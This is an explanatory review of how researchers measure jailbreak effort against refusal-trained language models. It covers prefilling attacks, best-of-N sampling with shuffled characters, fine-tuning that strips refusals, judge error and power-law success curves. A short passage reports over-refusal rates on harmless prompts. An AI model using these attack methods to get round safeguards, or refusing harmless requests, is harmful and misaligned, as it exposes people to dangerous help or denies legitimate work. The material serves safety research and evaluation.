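# What attacker effort reveals about the depth of safety training in language models

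## Refusal training, jailbreak attempts and the meanings of depth

Developers train most widely used large language models to decline requests for harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon. This refusal training works well on plainly worded requests but less well against people who try to get around it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to provide harmful help despite this training. Some jailbreaks work after only a few tries, and some researchers take this as a sign that refusal training changes a model only superficially. The strength of that evidence depends on how researchers count tries and successes, and on what they mean by "superficial".

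### How a model learns to refuse

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write a response, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the draw is random, the model can refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is.

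Before refusal training, a model has only learned to continue text. Refusal training usually starts with supervised examples: developers pair harmful requests with written refusals and mix these pairs with ordinary questions and answers. For a request x and a wanted response made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training lowers the sum

−log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁),

where π is the probability the model gives to each token, given everything before it. In other words, the model learns to imitate the refusal token by token. It doesn't take many examples. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which draws on earlier experiments, a training set with about 5% refusals is often enough for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

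Developers then refine the behaviour by comparing responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same request and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI trained its o3 model with a supervised stage followed by reinforcement learning, and rewarded the model for refusing when it should. For GPT-5, the company changed the reward to a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe response receives no reward, but a general, harmless answer to a doubtful request can now receive a higher reward than a bare refusal.

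Safety training can greatly reduce harmful responses, but it can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained versions of one base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and tested each on 420 harmful prompts, some plain and some disguised. The base model gave harmful responses to 65.5% of them, the supervised version to 34.3% and a preference-trained version to 1.2%, although the last two were not trained on identical data. The supervised version also refused 59.6% of a set of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, and the preference-trained version refused 34.4%. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) attribute such mistakes to the model learning to refuse on phrases that occurred in the harmful training requests, including harmless phrases.

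### Kinds of attack

An attempt is one prompt to the model and one response from it. Attacks differ in how they arrive at the next prompt, and Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, sort published attacks partly on that basis. Five kinds matter for questions of effort:

- A static attack applies a fixed transformation to the request, such as a cipher or a stock role-play, and ignores the model's replies.
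- One-shot persuasion rewords the request once, for instance with an appeal to authority or a professional pretext.
- Repeated sampling sends the same request many times, or randomly varied copies of it (best-of-N sampling), and counts a success if any response is harmful.
- Adaptive search uses the model's replies to rewrite the prompt, often with a second language model doing the rewriting, and may pursue several lines at once while dropping the weak ones.
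- A gradient-based attack uses a model's internal parameters to calculate which changes to the prompt would make a compliant response more likely.

The effort behind a single attempt varies widely across these attacks. A gradient-based attack may run hundreds of computation steps before anyone reads a response, whereas repeated sampling needs no preparation.

### Success rates, survival and hazard

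The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful response. Some studies instead report the share of attempts that do, which gives a different number. ASR@N is the share of requests that get a harmful response at least once within N attempts, so it cannot fall as N grows.

The attack success rate (ASR) can rise a lot with more attempts, even if the attack itself gets no better. If each attempt at a request has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, or about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392. The figure of 392 comes from a published study that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes. The study reported an ASR of 89% for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a gradient-based rival, but it used the best of 392 responses per request for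 the first figure and a single response for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

Medical statistics also supplies better tools. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) treats the first jailbreak of each request as an event in time, as a clinical trial treats a relapse. The survival curve gives the share of requests not yet jailbroken after each step. The hazard at a step is the chance that a request is jailbroken at that step, given that it has not been jailbroken before.

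In a made-up example, an attacker makes up to five attempts at each of ten requests. The model complies with three requests on the first attempt, two on the second, one on the third and one on the fifth. It refuses all five attempts at the remaining three.

| Attempt | Unbroken beforehand | First successes | Hazard | Survival afterwards | ASR@N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 3/10 = 30% | 70% | 30% |
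| 2 | 7 | 2 | 2/7 ≈ 29% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1/5 = 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0/4 = 0% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 = 25% | 30% | 70% |

Survival and ASR@N always add up to 100%. The hazard provides separate information because its denominator shrinks as requests break. Between attempts 1 and 2, the number of new successes falls from three to two, but the hazard barely changes. Fewer requests remained, and they were about as easy to break as before.

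The three unbroken requests are censored observations, because nobody knows whether they would have broken on attempt 6, much later or never. The seven requests that did break took 2.1 attempts on average, but this figure makes the model look misleadingly fragile because it excludes the requests that held out longest. It also depends on the attacker's budget. If the attacker had stopped after two attempts, the average among successes would have been 1.4. A survival curve avoids the problem by keeping each censored request in the count until the attacker stopped trying it.

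### Why the judge matters more as attempts multiply

A judge, more often a model than a person, decides whether each response counts as harmful, and more attempts give it more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and that its errors are independent. Over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%, so an attack that never succeeded would show an ASR@50 of nearly 40%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives this calculation and also reports an experiment in which Llama 2-7B was given 50 harmful requests, 100 times each, in the same words. A judge that only looked for the absence of refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successfully jailbroken. A language model with a stricter scoring guide counted 50%, and one person's informal reading came to about 42%. Some of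 the responses counted as successes were incoherent.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested automatic judges against 6,642 human labels and found them only slightly better than chance on the output of attacks. This may understate their overall accuracy, because the human labelers saw only responses that one automatic judge had already flagged, and these are likely to be the harder cases. In one comparison, best-of-N sampling, which drew up to 10,000 responses per request, had the highest attack success rate of the attacks tested, but it fell to the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

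One remedy is to collect more than one verdict. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a jailbreak only if the same judge calls it harmful every time in a series of repeated calls, which removes errors caused by chance in the judge's output. A panel of different judges can also catch a single judge's blind spots. Neither method corrects mistakes that all the judges share, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Judges can still be accurate in some settings. Talokar and colleagues checked 260 verdicts from the judge that decided whether each stage of an attack had met its aim, and human annotators agreed with 99% of the positive ones.

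### Four things that "deep" can mean

Refusal training can be deep in the sense that its effects reach far into the response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) introduced this usage in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call safety alignment shallow if training has mainly changed the first few tokens of a response, and deep if the model can recover and refuse after a harmful opening. They found shallow alignment in the models they examined. Ordinary refusal training does little to teach this recovery. People who write example refusals don't begin them with harmful text, and in reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the scoring system has little to correct.

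Depth can also mean that safety training holds across many phrasings of a request. It failed to hold when Yuan and colleagues asked o3 for technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material at a distance, using two wordings that sought exactly the same information. The model answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

Another measure is the chance of failure on the requests the model is worst at refusing. A model may refuse nearly always and still comply with some requests once in a hundred tries, and an average can hide this. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled responses from Llama 2 chat models under many settings, single attempts succeeded about 20% of the time on average at all but the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Many requests had become less likely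 to succeed, but others had gone from almost no chance of success to a small one, which is enough over 49 attempts.

Finally, "deep" may just mean hard to defeat, in the sense that an attack takes a lot of computing, money or skilled labour. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measures effort in hours of human attack, estimated from the times of participants' queries and a survey of the hours they reported. Because the safeguards in that study were classifiers around a model, those hours measure the effort spent attacking the whole system. The model's own refusal training might be far easier to defeat.

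A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. Six static disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates, succeeded in 80 of 46,956 runs, or 0.17%. Adaptive tree search succeeded in 667 of 7,826 runs, or 8.52%. The two rates are not quite comparable, since each request faced six static disguises but only one tree search, which itself involves many prompts. But the static disguises succeeded on at most 80 of the requests, or about 1%. The model's refusals therefore held against a wide range of stock disguises but still took little effort to defeat, because the successful searches ran automatically, with no human expert, and mostly needed only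 one or two rounds of rewriting.

### The inference from early success

The argument that connects attacker effort to depth has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Attacks that succeed against refusal training tend to succeed early, within the first few attempts or steps.
2. If refusal training were deep, attacks would succeed late or not at all.
3. Therefore refusal training is shallow.

The argument is valid as long as "deep" and "early" keep the same meaning throughout. Its first premise is an empirical claim. Franco, for example, reports that successes in adaptive search were "front-loaded", with more than half of the tree-search successes against the model Fable 5 coming at the first step. Such a finding depends on how the study defines a step, how it treats requests the model never fulfilled, and which judge it uses to identify successes.

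The premise about what deep training would do is harder to check, and researchers sometimes rely on something like it without stating it. Nguyen and colleagues found that Llama 2 gave no harmful response to any of 50 requests on a single plain attempt, but gave one to half of the requests within 100 attempts. They hypothesise that this reflects "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion", meaning that training has made harmful responses rare without ruling them out. Their argument is related but different, because it starts from the fact that repeated attempts succeed, whether or not they succeed early.

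Qi and colleagues describe a mechanism that would support the premise if depth means how far into a response the protection extends. If refusal training acts mainly on the opening tokens, a single sampled opening that doesn't refuse can lead the model to comply, since little in its training would return it to refusing. Repeated sampling would then need to produce only one such opening. A model with protection further into the response could begin to comply and still refuse a sentence later.

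## Where in a response refusal training changes the model

Qi and colleagues hypothesized that refusal training mainly changes how a response begins. They tested this shallow-alignment hypothesis on Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. Each developer had published a base version, trained only to continue text, and an aligned version, which also had safety training. The researchers could therefore run the same text through both versions and see where they differed.

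### Comparing two versions of a model token by token

The comparison uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. At a given position in a response it equals

Σᵥ π_aligned(v) · log( π_aligned(v) / π_base(v) ),

where v runs over every token in the vocabulary, and both versions compute their probabilities from the same request and the same preceding tokens. The divergence is zero if the two versions agree exactly. It grows as the aligned version puts more probability on tokens to which the base version gives little.

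Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. If the aligned version gives them probabilities of 99% and 1%, and the base version 20% and 80%, the divergence is about 1.54. If the probabilities later in the response are 60% and 40% in one version and 50% and 50% in the other, the divergence is about 0.02.

Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They then ran both versions of each model through these answers and averaged the divergence at each position. In both families, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned version assigned much the same probabilities to the next token as a version that had never learned to refuse.

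A falling curve doesn't prove that safety training neglected the later tokens. Earlier studies cited by Qi and colleagues found that ordinary instruction training also changes a model most at the start of a response. Text becomes more predictable as it goes on, so two competent models tend to agree about the twentieth word of an answer however they were trained. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change the opening of a response and record what the model writes next.

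### Supplying the opening words

Llama-2-7B-Chat, the aligned Llama model, began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests, and the aligned Gemma model began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Qi and colleagues supplied openings like these to the base models and let them write the rest. With no opening supplied, the Llama base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests. That rate fell to 14.4% with the opening "I apologize" and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". With the longer opening, the Gemma base model's rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

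The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text that a response that begins as a refusal continues as one. Safety training could therefore make a model look almost completely safe by making a few opening words of refusal likely, without changing anything else. To test whether training actually does this, the researchers ran the experiment in reverse.

Prefilling means fixing the first words of a model's response and letting the model continue. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can do this, and some companies have offered it as a feature. The attack success rate (ASR) against Llama-2-7B-Chat was 42.1% with the first five tokens of a harmful answer prefilled, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty.

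Most of the rise came from the first five tokens, as the hypothesis predicts, but the curve levelled off well below 100%. This may be partly because the judge counted only responses with the highest of five harm scores. Even the base model reached only 68.6% on plain requests. Still, the aligned model did not continue every harmful opening, so "only a few tokens deep" exaggerates slightly, even for the model on which the phrase was based.

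### Removing refusals by further training

Another way to study this is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% at the start to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Each step used 64 examples, so six steps amount to fewer than four passes through the 100 examples.

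The researchers also measured the training loss at each token position. The loss is high when the model gives a token a low probability. It was high for the first few tokens of the harmful answers and much lower for the rest, and most of the change from fine-tuning occurred in the opening. A model with protection throughout the response would also have given the later tokens low probabilities, and fine-tuning would have had to raise the probabilities at every position.

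As a check, they repeated the attack with a modified training rule that penalised changes to the first five tokens of a response much more heavily than changes to later tokens. After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the standard rule. Limiting changes to the first few tokens was enough to keep most of the refusals, at least for requests phrased in the ordinary way.

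### Newer models, and models that reason first

All of this describes small models available in 2024. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found the same decline in Llama-3.1-8B, a later model of similar size. The divergence between its aligned and base versions fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 within twenty tokens. Prefilling four tokens produced a harmful response 47.5% of the time.

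Larger and more recent models are also vulnerable. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 prefilled tokens reduced refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in a range of models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. The researchers measured refusals, not harm, by searching the next 50 tokens for phrases such as "I cannot", so a harmless response without such a phrase would still have counted as a failure to refuse.

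Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, covering 50 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from six providers. They tried up to 115 different response openings for each of 179 harmful requests, and counted an attempt as successful only if two automatic judges both found the response harmful. Every model produced harmful responses, and model size made little difference. For most of the recent large models, close to 100% of the requests succeeded with at least one opening.

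Because these are best-of-115 results, they should be compared with 115 attempts without prefilling, which Struppek and colleagues also ran. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful responses to 83% of the requests under that condition, so prefilling could add little. Other models refused nearly every request until the researchers prefilled the opening of the response, so their results are evidence of the opening's role in refusal.

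The hypothesis that refusal training protects only the opening of a response doesn't fully explain why some openings work much better than others. Across six recent models, generic expressions of agreement succeeded for only 19.6% of requests on average, compared with 47.1% for agreement that named the request and more for elaborate openings. If only the opening were protected, any opening that wasn't a refusal should work. These models often recover from a generic opening, so their protection extends past the first words, though not far enough to withstand a better-chosen opening.

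Many recent models also write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer, so the decision to refuse can come before the answer starts. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested this on four open models by generating several chains of thought for the same request and several answers for each chain. The answers varied much less once the chain was fixed, which means that the reasoning affects the outcome.

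The researchers then took the requests where reasoning made the most difference and regenerated the rest of the text from successive points in the reasoning. In a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome, and sentences with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. This looks like the old shallow pattern, moved to the start of the reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its safety policies, the outcome developed gradually over the whole chain of reasoning.

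Struppek and colleagues saw a similar difference under attack. When they prefilled the reasoning of the larger GPT-OSS-120B, they got harmful responses to only 25% of requests, though other ways of presetting its output raised the figure to 99% or more. The same attack worked on 75% of requests to Alibaba's Qwen3-Next Thinking. Several other reasoning models produced harmful content in the chain of thought and then refused in the final answer. The researchers count these cases as successful attacks, which is reasonable when an attacker can read the reasoning but would overstate the risk where the developer hides it.

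In some reasoning models, the weak point is at the end of the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) measured how strongly a model's internal activity points towards refusal as it reasons. It found that in models with poor safety scores, this signal stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models, such as Phi and the reasoning version of Qwen3, showed little or no drop.

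The shallow pattern can be avoided, but it remains the usual starting point. In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* (2026) still described current models as known to be shallow, and proposed making the safety decision in an explicit assessment before the answer. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains a model to reason about safety, reports that the model's divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to harmful requests and low on ordinary ones.

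### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data, which almost never contains a response that starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Later researchers look for a cause in how training calculates its updates. These updates follow the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change in each parameter that would most reduce the loss.

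According to Bach and colleagues, early tokens receive stronger gradients because each one forms part of the context for every token after it, so the parameters that shape it receive corrections from many terms in the loss. A late token contributes only its own term, and its signal has to pass through a longer and more complicated context. Training therefore changes the model's behavior fully at the start of the response but only partly in the rest.

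They looked for the unfinished parts by counting "base-favored tokens", which are still more probable under the base version than under the aligned one. In harmful contexts they counted about 45 at the earliest positions and 35 from the fifteenth token onwards, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. The most frequent were end-of-text markers, line breaks and punctuation, not harmful words.

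These counts support the explanation only loosely. If base-favored tokens mark incomplete learning, they should be more common later in the response, but they are less common. Bach and colleagues attribute the early ones to competing pressures during training, which is possible but makes the measure hard to interpret. Their intervention is more persuasive. Penalising these tokens during generation cut the success rate of four-token prefilling from 47.5% to 0.2%. Some difference between the aligned and base versions therefore remains at later positions, and magnifying it restores refusals. The experiment doesn't show why training left the difference so small.

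*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) gives a simpler account. A base model will continue a refusal once one has begun. In training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The correction therefore has size 0.9 when p is 10% but only 0.05 when p is 95%. The opening words of a refusal are improbable under a base model and produce large corrections, while the words that follow are predictable and change it little.

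Lyu and colleagues checked this on the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful requests, each with one refusal and one harmful response. In both kinds of response, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions. It settled well below the near-certainty that their proof assumes, so the proof describes an idealised case of a real tendency. That tendency would also explain why the words "I apologize, but I cannot" made a base model almost harmless.

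Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a stronger conclusion about training that scores complete responses for harm, as reinforcement learning does. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished response, given its first t tokens. Young proves that the gradient at position t is the covariance between hₜ and the effect of the parameters on the choice of that token. If every available token leaves the expected harm unchanged, the covariance is zero and that position contributes nothing to the training update.

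Young defines the harm horizon as the point in a response after which no token receives any signal from the harm score. If a response opens with a refusal and will be harmless however it continues, the horizon lies at the end of the opening. More generally, the gradient at position t is at most a constant times √Iₜ, where Iₜ is the average squared change in expected harm when token t appears. On this view, shallow alignment is the best solution to the objective that developers set, and neither more data nor longer training on that objective would deepen it.

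The theorem's conclusion depends on its premise that the opening of a response determines the harm. The analysis of where training ends up also assumes that training can adjust each position separately. A real model uses the same parameters at every position, so learning to refuse at the start may also affect what comes later. The existing experiments don't establish which explanation is right. The explanations from Qi, Lyu and Young all predict that a model would learn to recover if its training included responses that begin harmfully and end in refusal, so the success of that remedy can't distinguish between them.

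### Signs of harm inside the model

Zhang and colleagues found that a model continuing a harmful answer still represents it as harmful. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's hidden states (the lists of numbers it computes at each token). They tested whether the probes could distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones at many points in a response, in models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families.

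Harmful and harmless responses were hard to separate at the last token the model had written, and became harder to separate as the response grew. Zhang and colleagues then inserted, partway through the response, the special tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. A linear probe on the hidden states at those tokens could tell the two kinds of response apart with more than 99.5% accuracy. The two kinds overlapped there immediately after the prompt but separated as more of the harmful text accumulated, and the probe still caught nearly all harmful responses after 2,500 tokens.

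A probe can accurately detect information that the model doesn't use. A long harmful answer is obviously harmful, so we should expect a language model's hidden states to reflect that. But the inserted tokens also changed behaviour. Many of the models stopped and refused when they reached them, and Claude Sonnet 4 went back to refusing more than 95% of the time even after 500 harmful tokens. Zhang and colleagues turned this into a defence. This result suggests that training has tied refusal to the start of the model's turn, where nearly all the training examples of refusal occur.

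So a model can be shallow in its outputs while its internal states separate harmful from harmless text at any depth. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, makes a similar distinction. It accepts that researchers have located components responsible for refusal in particular models, but warns that this doesn't make safety as a whole "merely an appended filter".

### From token depth to the number of attempts

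The hypothesis has a direct consequence for attackers who simply keep trying. Let e be the chance that a response escapes the refusal opening, and c the chance that it then goes on to give harmful help. The per-request success probability is e × c, and the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − e × c)ᴺ.

Qi and colleagues use the same split to describe the extreme case. Training could reduce the probability of a harmful first token to zero and leave the probability of the rest of the response, given that token, at one. The model would then never produce the harmful response in normal use, even though training had changed only the first token's probability.

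Less extreme values show how much depth helps. A c of 0.5 is close to what Qi and colleagues measured in Llama-2-7B-Chat after ten prefilled tokens, and a c of 0.03 is close to what they measured after training the model to recover from harmful openings. The values of e are made up.

| Escapes the refusal opening (e) | Continues harmfully (c) | Success per attempt | Success within 100 attempts | Non-refusing openings expected in 100 attempts |
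|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 39% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.0003 | 3% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 39% | 10 |

If two models are equally good at opening with a refusal, the number of attempts an attacker needs measures how deep their protection goes. Between two such models, greater depth reduces the chance of success within 100 attempts from 39% to 3%, and an attacker would need about 1,670 attempts against the deeper model to reach 39%.

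Usually nobody knows whether two models are equally good at opening with a refusal. The model in the last row fails to do so ten times as often as the model in the first, but after such a failure it is only a tenth as likely to go on to give harmful help. Repeated attempts therefore succeed at the same rate against both models, and no number of queries could tell them apart. Early success is weak evidence of shallow alignment in this sense, because it could equally come from a model that often fails to open with a refusal.

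The responses contain more information than the count. In the first case an attacker would see about one non-refusing opening in 100 attempts, and in the last about ten, most of which would turn back into refusals. A researcher who recorded how each response began, as well as whether the attack worked, could estimate e and c separately. Prefilling measures c more directly but imperfectly, because the model might not have written the opening that the researcher imposes. A jailbreak prompt can also raise both values, since a convincing pretext makes the model less likely to refuse at the start and less likely to return to a refusal later.

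### Refusals that turn harmful

The formula leaves out responses that open with a refusal and then give harmful help. Franco read a random selection of responses from Anthropic's Fable 5.1 to one-shot persuasion, all of which five judge models had unanimously rated harmful. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports that about a fifth of them opened in a refusing, defensive or educational way and then supplied the substance of what the attacker wanted. In one, the model declined on the grounds that the request described emotional abuse, then listed the manipulative tactics as things to recognise.

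Adding this route changes the success probability to

e × c + (1 − e) × r,

where r is the chance that a response which opens with a refusal later becomes harmful. If a fifth of successes come through the second term, then making the opening perfectly reliable would still leave that fifth untouched. The true share may be smaller, because an educational opening isn't quite a refusal, and Franco's reading was a small manual check on one model and one kind of attack. Even so, it contradicts the simple picture in which the first words decide everything, and with it the premise behind Young's harm horizon.

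It also affects measurement, because anyone who classified these responses by their first sentence would have recorded them as refusals. Franco warns about this with human reviewers, but the warning applies equally to automatic searches for refusal phrases, which can make a model look safer than it is.

Lyu and colleagues produced the same failure more artificially. They intervened in responses that were already well into a refusal, and more than 75% of those responses turned harmful in both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it. They conclude that token depth is only part of the problem, and that the more basic weakness is that models tend to continue whatever their most recent words have begun, at any point in the response.

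### Whether all jailbreaks work the same way

The shallow-alignment hypothesis is attractive partly because it would give many attacks the same explanation, that they get the model past the refusal opening. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) provide a way to test this explanation in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests, and ran them on five small open-weight models. They then trained probes on the hidden state at the prompt's last token to predict whether an attempt would succeed. A model computes the first token of its response from this state, so any common effect on the opening should be visible there.

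The probes predicted the success of attack methods they were trained on with at least 70% accuracy in every model and over 80% in three, compared with 50% for guessing. For a method left out of training, average accuracy was typically under 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was the Mistral model, which had no safety fine-tuning. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. They could also make harmful responses more or less common by using the probes to alter the models' hidden states, so the features do not merely correlate with an attack's success.

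This is evidence against a single internal mechanism, but it doesn't rule out a single weak point, because several different internal changes could lead to the same non-refusing first word. The probes may also have learned surface features of particular attacks, especially since few attacks succeeded against the better-protected models.

Attacks also differ widely in practice. Against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the median method succeeded 4% of the time and the best 40%. The chance of escaping the refusal opening therefore depends on both the model and the attack, and the number of attempts one method needs is a poor guide to how many another would need against the same model.

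## Repeated sampling and the shape of the success curve

The number of attempts an attack needs is easiest to study when nothing else about the attack changes. Best-of-N sampling comes close to that, because nearly all the effort goes into repeated attempts. Several research groups have measured how success grows with the number of attempts and fitted formulas to the results. The exponent in these formulas may not measure how deep a model's refusal training goes, though it is easy to read it that way.

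### Up to 10,000 versions of one request

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, to eight models up to 10,000 times each. Before each attempt, a program shuffled letters within words, switched capitals at random and changed the occasional character, while keeping the request readable. GPT-4o judged the responses, and the attack on each request stopped at its first success. The researchers then reviewed every flagged response by hand to remove false alarms.

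Within 10,000 attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given harmful help with 78% of the requests and GPT-4o with 89%. When asked once in plain words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had helped with 0.6%, or one request in 159. On the Claude and GPT models, between 53% and 71% of the successes came within the first 100 attempts, compared with 22% to 30% on Google's Gemini models. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current models, but researchers still disagree about the shape of the curves.

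The share of early successes is probably too high. Hughes and colleagues estimated what 100 attempts would achieve by reshuffling the recorded attempts for each request many times and averaging the results, rather than by rerunning the attack. But each record ended at its first success, so a reshuffle could only leave that success in place or move it earlier. If an attack on a request succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, the true chance of success within 100 attempts is 9.5%, but this method would put it at about 28%.

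Over 500 attempts, the altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as the same requests resent unchanged, depending on the model. The attack still worked with the temperature set to zero, which removes most of the model's randomness, though the final success rate on text dropped by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points.

Hughes and colleagues also re-sent the exact prompts that had worked. Across text, images and speech, an average of only about 20% of the new responses were harmful. For text alone the figure was about 30%, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They conclude that the attack exploits randomness and doesn't find prompts that work reliably.

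An attacker needs luck both in drawing a good version of a request and in drawing a harmful response to it. If all versions were equally good, a request that needs about 1,000 attempts would succeed about 0.1% of the time on a retry, whichever version the attacker resent. Retry rates of 15% to 46% mean that a few versions are far better than the rest. But as long as every attempt uses a fresh version, only the average success rate over versions affects the number of attempts needed. That average is the per-request success probability, and it stays the same from one attempt to the next.

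### The power law

Hughes and colleagues found that a simple formula fitted the success curves of most models:

−log(ASR@N) = a · N^(−b).

Once attacks have succeeded on most requests, −log(ASR@N) nearly equals the share of requests on which they have not, so under the formula that share falls as a power of the number of attempts. The exponent b sets how fast it falls, and the coefficient a sets the overall level. On logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line with slope −b.

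The published attack success rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000. A power law through those two points has an exponent of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves −log(ASR@N). At that rate, reaching 90% would take about 220,000 attempts in total.

To test the formula, the researchers fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the final rates. The predictions were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points across text, images and speech, and by 4.4 for text alone. They were consistently too low for the models with the highest final rates, and GPT-4o's measured curve bent below the straight line. Both are small signs that a power law may not be quite the right formula.

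### Why the average falls so slowly

A power law is surprising here. If each independent attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially with N. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reexamined the best-of-N data and confirmed that this chance falls exponentially for individual requests, even though the average over requests follows a power law.

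This happens because requests differ in how likely each attempt is to succeed. The chance that a given request resists every attempt falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the rate varies between requests. After N attempts, nearly all requests with a success probability well above 1/N have broken and nearly all those well below it have not, so the requests still intact are roughly those with a probability under 1/N. If the share of requests with a probability under x is proportional to x^b, the share still intact is proportional to N^(−b).

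Schaeffer and colleagues make this exact. Let f(p) be the density of success probabilities across requests. If f(p) is close to C · p^(b−1) as p approaches zero, then for large N

−log(ASR@N) ≈ C · Γ(b) · N^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, a standard extension of the factorial. They also prove the converse under mild regularity conditions. A power law with exponent b appears if and only if the success probabilities have this kind of tail near zero.

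The exponent depends only on the requests whose success probabilities are close to zero. Requests that succeed 5% or 50% of the time affect only the early part of the curve. If success probabilities are spread evenly from zero upwards, the exponent is 1, and it gets smaller as more requests cluster near zero. If the probabilities stop short of zero, survival eventually falls exponentially instead of following a power law.

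In the best-of-N data, the attack success rate against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law allows. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request had succeeded at least once within the sampling budget, so the data contained no tail of requests that almost never succeed. This fits the theorem, which predicts a departure from the power law when that tail is missing.

The same pattern appears where safety training plays no part. Earlier work found a power law when small models repeatedly attempt mathematics problems, and Schaeffer and colleagues explain it in the same way, by a tail of problems that the models almost never solve. A power law is therefore not specific to refusal training.

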